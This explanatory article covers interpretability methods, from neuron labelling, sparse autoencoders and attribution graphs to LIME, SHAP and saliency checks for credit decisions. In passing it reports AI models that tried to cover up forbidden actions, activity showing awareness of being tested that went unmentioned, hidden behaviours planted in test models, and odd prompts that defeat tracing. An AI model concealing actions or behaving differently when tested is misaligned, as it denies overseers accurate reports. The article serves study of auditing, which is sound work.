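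Shone and Dunlap find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning in most of them. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

The 1% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so the first does not confirm the second. A neuron can respond to unrelated inputs and still pass if it contributes the same thing each time. Someone who wants to know *which* John the model is about to name would have to look at other neurons.

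### From one neuron to the whole network

Goodfire's sparsity figures come from a single model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai, a group that posts on the forum LessWrong, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Six were mixtures of experts and 17 were dense, meaning every neuron takes part in processing every token. The group allowed each model the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons the model had to keep.

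In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Google's Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model had 36 times as many neurons in total, so the number needed for each token rose about 20-fold. That number also rose in the other families, though by much less.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
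|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The group also found that Goodfire's headline figure understates how many neurons its model needs. Tigges and colleagues left untouched the one expert that is active for every token. When that expert is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers that share to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends each expert only some of the tokens. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The group has not yet run this check on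 Goodfire's model and doubts that the result will hold there, because that model's router depends much less on what the token is.

The post measures how many neurons a model needs, not whether each has one job, so it doesn't show that neurons are unreadable, despite its title. inneratom-ai plan a separate labelling study to test the 90% figure. The post has had no more peer review than the work it criticises. The counts still matter to anyone who wants to know why a model produced a particular output. A full account of one token from the largest Gemma 3 model would have to cover 286,000 activations, even if each had a perfect label. The applicant with 500 readable trees had the same problem on a smaller scale.

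An average rise in loss can also hide a severe failure on a few tokens. If the loss again starts at 2, a 2.9% rise could mean that every token becomes slightly harder to predict, or that 199 tokens out of 200 are unaffected while the probability of the correct answer on the remaining one falls about 100,000-fold. In a similar reply to Goodfire, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that how interpretable a model looks depends on the prompts researchers sample. One of the original purposes of interpretability was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations, which an ordinary sample of text may not contain.

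Nanda's second objection concerns combinations of neurons. In the example Hindustan Times gives, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. Labeling each part correctly would not reveal the plan. Even pairs are too numerous to check one by one, since 286,000 active neurons form about 41 billion of them. Tigges and colleagues narrow the search by tracing which neurons influence one another, but their evidence concerns the roles of single neurons and does not guarantee that nothing is missing.

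Cammarata argues that understanding some parts of a network makes the rest easier to understand, much as each solved piece of a jigsaw puzzle or crossword constrains the pieces around it. He suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding just the parts people care about most, though he calls the stronger version of this claim highly speculative. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of MIT Technology Review's reporting, he also concedes that some readers have taken his claims too far and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

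The same digest includes two blunter criticisms. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay hardly more than a hunch and thinks the problems it addresses are as hard as they were before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center writes that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Potts spoke before the companion paper came out. Its experiments show that the idea is more than a hunch, at least for one model, but they do not answer his criticism that the problems are as hard as before. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because someone who knows the main job of most neurons may still not understand how the network works, just as someone with a good dictionary may be unable to follow an argument in a foreign language.

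A partial dictionary can still be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, and used them to detect harmful text without further training. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that developers had hidden in test models. An auditor can do this by finding the few neurons that reveal a behaviour, without explaining the rest of the network.

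## Can a network's whole computation be traced?

An auditor who finds a revealing neuron still does not know what activated it or how it changed the answer. Finding out requires tracing the computation from the prompt to the output. Most attempts so far have traced internal features rather than neurons, because researchers thought superposition made neurons unreadable.

### Splitting activity into features

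These features usually come from a sparse autoencoder. It takes x, the list of numbers that a model has computed at some layer, and converts it into a much longer list f, with one entry for each feature. It then rebuilds x from f as closely as it can:

f = max(0, W·x + b)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_n·d_n

Each d is the direction of one feature, with a length of 1, and x̂ is the rebuilt list. Gradient descent sets W, b and the directions to make this total as small as possible:

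(squared distance between x and x̂) + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_n)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes most entries of f to zero, and λ sets how much accuracy to give up for fewer active features. Researchers often penalise total activity rather than the number of active features, because that number changes in jumps and gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Another design has no penalty and keeps only the k largest entries.

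In the two-neuron network that stores five concepts, an image of a cat and a car gives activations of 1.31 and 0.95. An autoencoder that has learned the five directions can rebuild this point exactly with cat and car both at 1, for a total activity of 2. If it also had a direction halfway between the two, it could rebuild the same point with that one feature at 1.62, which the penalty favours because the total activity is lower. An autoencoder with room for more features may therefore learn "cat with car" as a single concept, although the network stores the two separately. The features an autoencoder learns depend on λ and n as well as on the network.

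Researchers call this feature splitting. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Circuit Tracing*, where they used a related tool to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and the features seemed to become narrower as the researchers allowed more of them.

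The rebuilt list never matches the original exactly. The remainder, x − x̂, which Ameisen and colleagues call "dark matter", is activity that the learned features do not account for. Some of it may be noise, but some may represent concepts too rare to have a feature. The size of the remainder alone does not show how much it affects the output.

Features at first looked much easier to interpret than neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, found that for 82% of features, no neuron's activity correlated with the feature's above 0.3. In random samples of 50 features and 50 neurons, the researchers also found that the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts. The 2026 neuron studies dispute this view of neurons, but most of the work on tracing is based on it.

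### From features to a graph

A sparse autoencoder describes the state of a network at one layer, not how the network computed it. For that, Ameisen and colleagues use a transcoder, which reads what goes into a layer of neurons and predicts what comes out. A language model also has attention layers, which move information between positions in the text. The method leaves these in place and works as follows:

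1. Train a transcoder to imitate the neurons, with a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty as before. In the "cross-layer" version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one.
2. Replace the neurons with the transcoder's features. The result is a copy of the model with more readable parts.
3. Run the original model on one prompt. Fix the copy's attention patterns (how much each position draws on each earlier one) at the values from that run. Wherever the features fail to reproduce a layer's output, add the missing amount as an "error node". On this prompt, the copy now gives exactly the same output as the original.
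4. Calculate how much each active feature adds to each later one: influence of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t
5. Delete the features and links that contribute little to the output, then group similar features by hand and label the groups. What remains is the attribution graph.
6. Change the same features in the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

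The copy relies heavily on the corrections in the third step to match the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested an uncorrected copy of a small 18-layer research model, using prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Even with ten million features, the copy's most likely next token matched the original's only half the time.

With the attention patterns fixed, the influences in the fourth step add up. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 3 units of input from a "Texas" feature, 2 from a feature for naming capitals and 1 from an error node. Half of its input then comes from "Texas", and a sixth comes from the error node, which nobody can interpret. An error node has no inputs of its own, so that sixth can't be traced any further back.

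Ameisen and colleagues report two scores for how much a graph explains. In the 18-layer model, about 80% of the input to the most important nodes came from sources other than error nodes, but only 61% of the influence on the output led back to the words of the prompt. The second figure is lower because the losses multiply with each step. Paths averaged 2.3 steps, and 0.8 to the power of 2.3 is about 0.6. A simpler design, with a separate transcoder for each layer, did almost as well on the first score, at 78%. But its paths averaged 3.7 steps, and only 37% of the influence led back to the prompt.

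Both scores are for complete graphs, which can have millions of links even for a short prompt. To make a graph readable, the researchers have to give up some of the explanation. In one example, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87 on the first measure. Their default setting cut the graph to 55 nodes and lowered the score to 0.70.

### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. In one case they asked the model for a rhyming couplet and gave it the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

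The graph indicated that the model began selecting a rhyme before it started the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected this to happen only at the end of that line, since a language model produces one token at a time. At the line break, features for the rhyming sound were already active and fed into features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then raised the probability of that word at the end of the line. They also fed into features for comparisons, which promoted the word "like" earlier in the line.

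The researchers tested this in the original model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a line that led naturally to "habit" instead. In another test, they suppressed the features for both words and activated one for "green", trying this at different tokens. The last word changed only when they intervened at the line break. They then activated "rabbit" or "green" features in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the new line ended in the chosen word 70% of the time. For example, after a first line about the moon's gentle light, activating "rabbit" led the model to describe the path of "a lone white rabbit".

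These experiments are the strongest part of the case because they do not depend on the copy being accurate, and because the researchers chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects. They show that features at the line break can determine the rhyme and the words that lead up to it, but not that the graph contains everything that normally determines them. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their 30 million features missed the relevant words.

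### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including the rhyme. They add that even those graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Many failures come from holding the attention patterns fixed. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. The model predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but does not show why the model drew on that word, which is the interesting part. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature active on option B but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

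Error nodes can also hide the whole computation. When the researchers asked Claude for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals, it refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not trace what had activated the refusal features. The transcoder had learned from ordinary text and probably imitated the model badly on this prompt. This is a weakness in a safety tool, because people who attack a model often use strange prompts.

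A graph shows only active features, but an inactive one can matter just as much. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude's "can't answer" features are active by default, and that features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invented an answer, a researcher would have to pick out the "can't answer" features from tens of millions of inactive ones.

Finally, the copy may compute the same output in a different way. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by making the same change in the copy and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably from layer to layer. Individual links were more reliable. The graph's calculated influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first feature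 off.

Lindsey and colleagues write that finding nothing wrong with a model using their method would be only very modest evidence that the model is not dangerous, because the method could easily have missed a problem.

### Readable features in untrained networks

A method that finds structure in a trained network is less impressive if it finds similar structure in an untrained one. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained sparse autoencoders on versions of these models whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers.

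They scored the features with the usual automated method. A large language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to tell tokens that activate the feature from tokens that do not. In many settings, especially with the larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones. Scores were close to chance in a control version that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, which suggests that the test itself was working.

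This is probably because text already has a readable structure, which a random network mostly passes on. A feature that is active on one particular word is easy to describe and requires no learning. Heap and colleagues found that the trained and random networks did differ in how many different tokens activated each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in the random ones they still responded to only one or a few.

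The experiment shows that a high average readability score is not evidence that sparse autoencoders have found what a trained model learned, though they may still find something real. Interventions such as those in the rhyme case are better evidence, because they test whether a feature changes the output as well as whether its description fits.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the problem extends to most of the field's methods. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reports a similar result from running 300 film reviews through a randomly initialised language model. Parts of the network's activity correlated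 with whether a review was positive. The usual statistical correction would remove those correlations, but an effect can pass that correction and still be no larger than in a random network. The paper therefore recommends also running every analysis on a randomised copy of the model.

### Why one behaviour can have several circuits

A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out a computation. Researchers usually test one by removing components and checking whether the behaviour persists. The test works badly when other components in the network can take over from the ones removed.

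Suppose components A and B can each produce the right answer alone. If a researcher removes only one of them, the answer stays the same, so she might conclude that neither matters. If she keeps only A, the answer still stays the same, so A looks like the complete circuit, but another researcher can show the same for B. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination. The bank's applicant had the same problem when her income was one sufficient reason for the decision and her address and payment record were another.

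Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to use parallel paths when it completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and also a direct link from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the output changed to "Sacramento", so the path through Texas can control the answer. The experiment is weaker evidence of how much that path contributed to the original answer, because the direct link also contributed. They found parallel paths in almost every prompt they studied. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap report that models recall facts through several readable paths.

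In the simple example, researchers can remove A and B together or find a prompt that activates only one of them. In a real network, they don't know in advance which components back each other up, and a graph with only 55 nodes has 1,485 pairs and about 36 quadrillion subsets to consider. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites exhaustive searches of very small networks that found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, some of them in random networks.

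Several explanations can also fit because there is not enough data to tell which one is right, as when two sets of features reconstruct the same activity equally well. The paper calls this underspecification. Researchers can reduce it by allowing only simpler explanations, whereas overdetermination calls for more targeted interventions. The distinction matters most for unfamiliar inputs, because two circuits that agree on every prompt a researcher has tried may predict different behaviour on a new one.

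When a behaviour is overdetermined, a circuit can still be a true but partial description of it. If a network has two routes to an answer, a complete account would include both. It is a mistake to treat one circuit as the only mechanism, for example by assuming that removing it will make the behaviour disappear.

### Do these tools help in practice?

A partial account may be enough for developers if it helps them catch problems. The obvious alternative to a sparse autoencoder is a probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect something in a model's activity, such as harmful intent. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared the two methods under conditions that should have favoured sparse autoencoders: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. Autoencoder features did better on some datasets, but adding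 them to a toolkit of simpler methods did not consistently improve results.

Autoencoders initially seemed better than simple methods at exposing misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but the researchers later got similar results with simple methods. Their follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, still describes such tasks as the best current case for autoencoders, because a person can read the features and notice something unexpected. It also notes that newer autoencoder designs have not consistently done better on practical benchmarks.

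These results concern detection, where the developer already knows what to look for and has labelled examples of it. An auditor often doesn't know what to look for and has no labelled examples. In *Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders*, Der, Kamath and Thompson describe how Anthropic researchers use autoencoders to see which features were active in a transcript where a model behaved worryingly. These may include features for distress or for the model being tested. The researchers can then use the same features as probes to search other transcripts.

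Descriptions of features may not be enough to identify which ones matter. Preliminary work in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) suggests that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether changing it will change the model's behaviour. The number of features is another obstacle. *AuditBench* (2026), which tests auditing methods on models with hidden behaviours, gives an AI auditor the 50 most active features at each token of 50 prompts. Another model first discards features that concern only syntax, along with token positions where the features do not form a coherent group.

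Shone and Dunlap traced the hidden behaviours in their test models to particular neurons by comparing each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original. They also examined models trained to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A developer who looked only at the models' lower test scores could easily have missed this, so looking inside the models answered a practical question.

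A newer tool replaces the list of features with ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe another model's activity in words, and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. They used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released it, and found cases where the model's activity indicated that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. AI auditors with the tool also did better than those without it at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. The training rewards only accurate reconstruction and does not directly require the description to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods.

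None of these uses requires tracing a whole computation, and Anthropic's interpretability team no longer treats that as its main goal. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically focused on fully understanding networks by breaking them into readable parts, but had moved over the previous year towards research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason he gives is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the team now helps investigate why.

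## Do attribution methods reveal the reasons for a decision?

Someone who fails a credit check wants to know why, and a description of the model's neurons or circuits is little help to her. In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on what a company must tell such a person (C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit standing insufficient. Her credit score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

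Under the ruling summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It could also be appropriate to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation. CDBF, a Swiss banking-law centre, interprets the ruling in *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* as leaving the algorithm confidential while requiring an explanation of it. A company that claims that the material is a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

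Most explanations of complex models are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after the fact. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, warn that such an explanation may not match the true reasons for the prediction. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches those reasons.

### The smallest change that would alter the outcome

The court's remark about changed data describes a counterfactual explanation. A program looks for the input x′ that minimises

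distance(x, x′), subject to decision(x′) ≠ decision(x)

The scorecard applicant scored 37 and needed 40. One more year at her address, another £6,000 of income, or a clean payment record would each have given her the missing three points. Which change is smallest depends on how the bank compares pounds with years. If it divides each change by how much that variable typically varies, say £15,000 and five years, the extra income counts as 0.4 and the extra year as 0.2, so the program reports the extra year.

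Anyone who can run the model can check a counterfactual, however complicated the model is. Finding the smallest change that would reverse the refusal is hard for a large ensemble, but a counterfactual found by a quick search is still true of the model, even if a smaller change exists. A minimal sufficient reason instead lists values that guarantee the refusal.

A true counterfactual can still leave a lot out. An applicant who hears only about the extra year will not learn that her missed payment lowered her score by 15 points. The bank also chooses which counterfactual to report, and could avoid any that would embarrass it. Each counterfactual it reports discloses something about the model, and possibly about the people in its training data.

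### A simple model fitted near one case

Attribution methods instead give each input variable a share of the credit for the output. One of the best known is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed in 2016. It treats the model as a box that it can query but not open:

1. Make many altered copies of the applicant's data.
2. Run the model f on each copy z.
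3. Give each copy a weight π(z), which is larger for copies closer to the original.
4. Fit a simple model g, usually a weighted sum of a few variables, by minimising

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + (a penalty for the complexity of g)

The coefficients of g serve as the explanation, but they describe g, which resembles f only near this applicant, and the user has to decide what "near" means. In the two-tree model of loan repayment, the forecast jumps by 20 percentage points when income passes £30,000 and is flat on either side. The applicant earns £40,000. If the copies have incomes between £35,000 and £45,000, they are all above the jump, and income gets a coefficient of zero. If they are spread evenly between £20,000 and £60,000 with equal weights, the best straight line rises by about 0.56 points for every extra £1,000. She might conclude that a £10,000 raise would improve her forecast by 5.6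 points, when it would do nothing. The coefficient of zero could also mislead her, because losing a third of her income would lower her forecast by 20 points.

### Dividing the credit

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players who earned it together. It starts from the model's average output over some reference group and reveals the applicant's values one at a time. Each variable gets credit for the change in the expected output when its value appears. That change can depend on which values came earlier, so SHAP averages over every possible order:

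φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

N is the set of all n variables, S is a set of variables that does not contain i, and v(S) is the model's expected output given only the values of the variables in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the variables in S come before i. The credits always add up to the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output.

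For the scorecard, the formula reduces to the points per unit multiplied by the applicant's distance from the average. Suppose the average applicant earns £36,000, has lived at the same address for six years, has missed 0.2 payments and scores 53 points. Our applicant's credits are +2 for income, −6 for time at her address and −12 for the missed payment, so her score is 53 + 2 − 6 − 12 = 37. Income counted in her favour, yet a higher income would still have got her the loan. The sign of a credit also depends on the reference group. If the bank compares her with successful applicants, who earn £44,000 on average, her credit for income becomes −2, although neither she nor the scorecard has changed.

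The sum has a term for every set of variables. Twenty variables form 1,048,576 sets, so a general-purpose version called KernelSHAP usually estimates the credits from a sample of them. TreeSHAP doesn't need to sample for tree ensembles. Averages add up across trees, so a program can calculate the credits for each tree separately and sum them. Minimal sufficient reasons can't be calculated tree by tree in this way. The number of steps in TreeSHAP is roughly proportional to the number of trees times the leaves per tree times the square of the depth. For 500 trees of depth 6, that is about 1.2 million basic steps, which a laptop can do almost instantly. This speed has helped make SHAP popular.

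### Two variables that are always equal

The difficulty lies in calculating v(S), the expected output when only some values are known. A program has to fill in the other values, and there are two common ways to do this.

In a simple example, a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. The two variables are always equal in the data, and each is 0 or 1 with probability one half. The input to explain is (1,1). To fill in a missing value, one version of SHAP draws from the whole population, which breaks the correlation between the variables. The other draws only from people who share the known value, which keeps the correlation.

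| Known values | Expected output, correlation broken | Expected output, correlation kept |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

With two variables there are two orders, each with weight ½. If the program breaks the correlation:

φ₁ = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5

φ₂ = ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

If it keeps the correlation:

φ₁ = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25

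φ₂ = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25

Both pairs add up to 0.5 and both are correct, but they measure different things. The first version shows which variables the model's calculation uses, and the second shows how much an observer can learn about the output from each value. If x₁ stands for high income and x₂ for a wealthy postcode, a regulator who wants to know whether the formula contains postcode needs the first version, while the second is closer to what a regulator needs to find out whether postcode predicts who gets a loan. If a bank reports "SHAP values" without saying which version it used, neither regulator can use them to answer their question.

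The first version also has a weakness. A second model that outputs x₂ and ignores x₁ would make the same decision for every real person, yet its credits would be 0 and 0.5. The two models differ only on (1,0) and (0,1), which never occur. The training data favours neither model, so chance events in training may decide which one the bank gets. Simple models have the same problem. Mumuni and Mumuni note that when one input is a function of another, a linear model's coefficients no longer show enough about what each input contributes.

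Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) generalize this in *The Attribution Impossibility*. They argue that when variables are collinear, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and that the order within a collinear pair is as arbitrary as a coin flip. They propose averaging SHAP values over an ensemble of models. Averaging the two models above gives 0.25 and 0.25, which is stable but describes neither model. The paper is a preprint by independent researchers, who report that they checked the mathematics by machine with 305 theorems in the proof language Lean. This check supports the derivations but can't show that the definitions fit what a regulator needs.

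### Hiding a variable from the explanation

A dishonest bank could use a forbidden variable such as race and hide this from LIME and the correlation-breaking version of SHAP. Both methods query the model with artificial applicants, many of whom combine values that no real applicant has. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model can include a detector that separates real inputs from artificial ones. The model then uses race for real applicants and a harmless variable for artificial ones. Since most of the responses these methods collect are based on the harmless variable, they attribute the decisions to it.

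This takes deliberate effort, so it isn't evidence that LIME or SHAP explanations of ordinary models are misleading in this way. It matters for audits, because the company under investigation supplies the model. An auditor would do better to start with the model's decisions about real applicants, because changing those decisions to hide the discrimination would end it. Preserving the correlations between variables when computing SHAP also makes it rely less on artificial people, but it then gives credit to variables that the model doesn't use.

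### Heatmaps that survive the loss of the model

For images, an attribution method usually produces a saliency map, which marks the pixels given the most credit for the model's output. People tend to judge these maps by whether they highlight the right object. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the maps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the map at each stage with the original. In another test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it reached more than 95% accuracy on them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. The first network could only have memorised its data, and it did no better than guessing on new images.

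Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed the randomisation test. Their maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised, on every architecture and dataset they tried. Plain gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly, passed, and so did GradCAM. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, gave a mixed result. The bird was still visible in its maps after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, but the signs of the pixel scores, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the label, lost their correlation with the original almost immediately.

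Adebayo and colleagues found that the failing maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image without using any model. Guided Backpropagation works like the plain gradient but discards negative values as it passes back through the layers, and earlier theoretical work had suggested that this partly reconstructs the input image. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports this explanation, since all the methods it tested that leave the gradients unmodified did respond to random weights.

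Later work weakened the test but did not overturn its idea. An edge detector does well on a photograph of a single bird because the bird's outline is a plausible explanation for almost any model's decision. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained separate models to recognise each. Guided Backpropagation passed because it highlighted the object that determined the label.

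Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. A map of pure noise gets an excellent score because it changes completely every time. Randomising from the top also leaves the lower layers intact at first, and if those layers don't respond to a patch of lake, a faithful map should still give it no credit. They also covered parts of the image with a blurred copy to see whether the parts with the most credit affected the output most. On this check, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. Blurred patches are unnatural inputs too, so this check isn't decisive either, but the reversed ranking shows that neither test measures faithfulness by itself.

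Researchers still use randomisation, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies it to a new method as a complementary diagnostic and cites the objections. A bank can learn little from this work about its own tools. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which tabulates the published evidence method by method, lists no randomisation results for LIME, KernelSHAP or TreeSHAP.

### What practitioners do when methods disagree

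Different attribution methods can give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such tools at work. Of these, 22 said they nearly always apply more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One described a loan refusal where one explanation showed a past bankruptcy making refusal more likely and another showed it making refusal less likely.

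The researchers then measured disagreement among six methods on four datasets. One network predicted the risk scores of criminal defendants from seven variables. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of these variables were negatively correlated for several defendants, meaning that variables ranked high by one method tended to be ranked low by the other. On a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs agreed on the position of fewer than one in ten of the 11 top-ranked words. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well when they scored whole regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad (an average of gradients over noisy copies) had a correlation of 0.001 across individual pixels.

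Some of this disagreement is less alarming than it sounds, because the methods measure different things. An applicant with an income of £30,000 would gain points by earning more, so the scorecard's slope for income is positive. Her SHAP credit for income is −3, because she earns £6,000 less than the average. Both values are correct, even though their signs differ. Krishna and colleagues' results on the defendants fit this explanation. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and both are slopes. Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input, and both measure contributions. The disagreement was between these two pairs. This explanation doesn't cover every case, though, since LIME and KernelSHAP explained image regions almost identically but diverged on text.

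How people choose between explanations is more worrying. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 participants from universities and companies pairs of conflicting explanations for the defendant model. When participants saw a disagreement, they picked KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was on offer and gradient times input only 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent its paper was, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. Someone who chooses explanations by intuition can't use them to discover that a model works in an unexpected way, which is a main reason for wanting an explanation.

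The paper reports that 86% resolve disagreements by arbitrary rules of thumb or don't know how to resolve them. This figure is based on only the 14 participants who had met disagreement in their own work and described what they did about it. Seven had personal heuristics, five had no method, and two proposed measuring how well each explanation fits the model.

Developers can also train a model so that explanation methods disagree less about it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between the methods to the training objective and lets developers choose how strongly to enforce it. This reduces confusion for users, but two methods can agree and both be unfaithful to the model.

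### A limit on what credits can show

Suppose the applicant has her SHAP credits and wants to know whether earning slightly more would raise her score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that the credits may not help her. Their theorem covers any method that is both *complete* and *linear*, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its credits add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline such as the average. It is linear if the credits for the sum of two models equal the sum of their separate credits. For a moderately rich class of models, a condition that neural networks easily meet, inferring a model's behavior from these credits can be no more accurate than random guessing.

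An example shows why. Take any model and add a correction that is zero for incomes between £35,000 and £45,000 and +20 for all others. If half the reference group has an income outside that range, the correction averages +10. The applicant earns £40,000, so the correction doesn't change the output for her or for anyone with an income close to hers. But by completeness it contributes 0 − 10 = −10 to her credit for income, and by linearity that −10 is added to the credit from the original model. A correction of −20 would have added +10. Corrections of other sizes can therefore give income any credit without changing the model's outputs near the applicant, so the credit can't be used to tell whether a raise would help.

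The theorem depends on the assumption that the models are rich. Nobody can add such a correction to the scorecard, because it gives every £2,000 the same single point. Someone who knows the average income can therefore tell the direction of the scorecard's slope from the credit given to income. Tree ensembles and neural networks are flexible enough to allow the correction. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that lack one of the two properties, such as the plain gradient, which measures the local slope directly.

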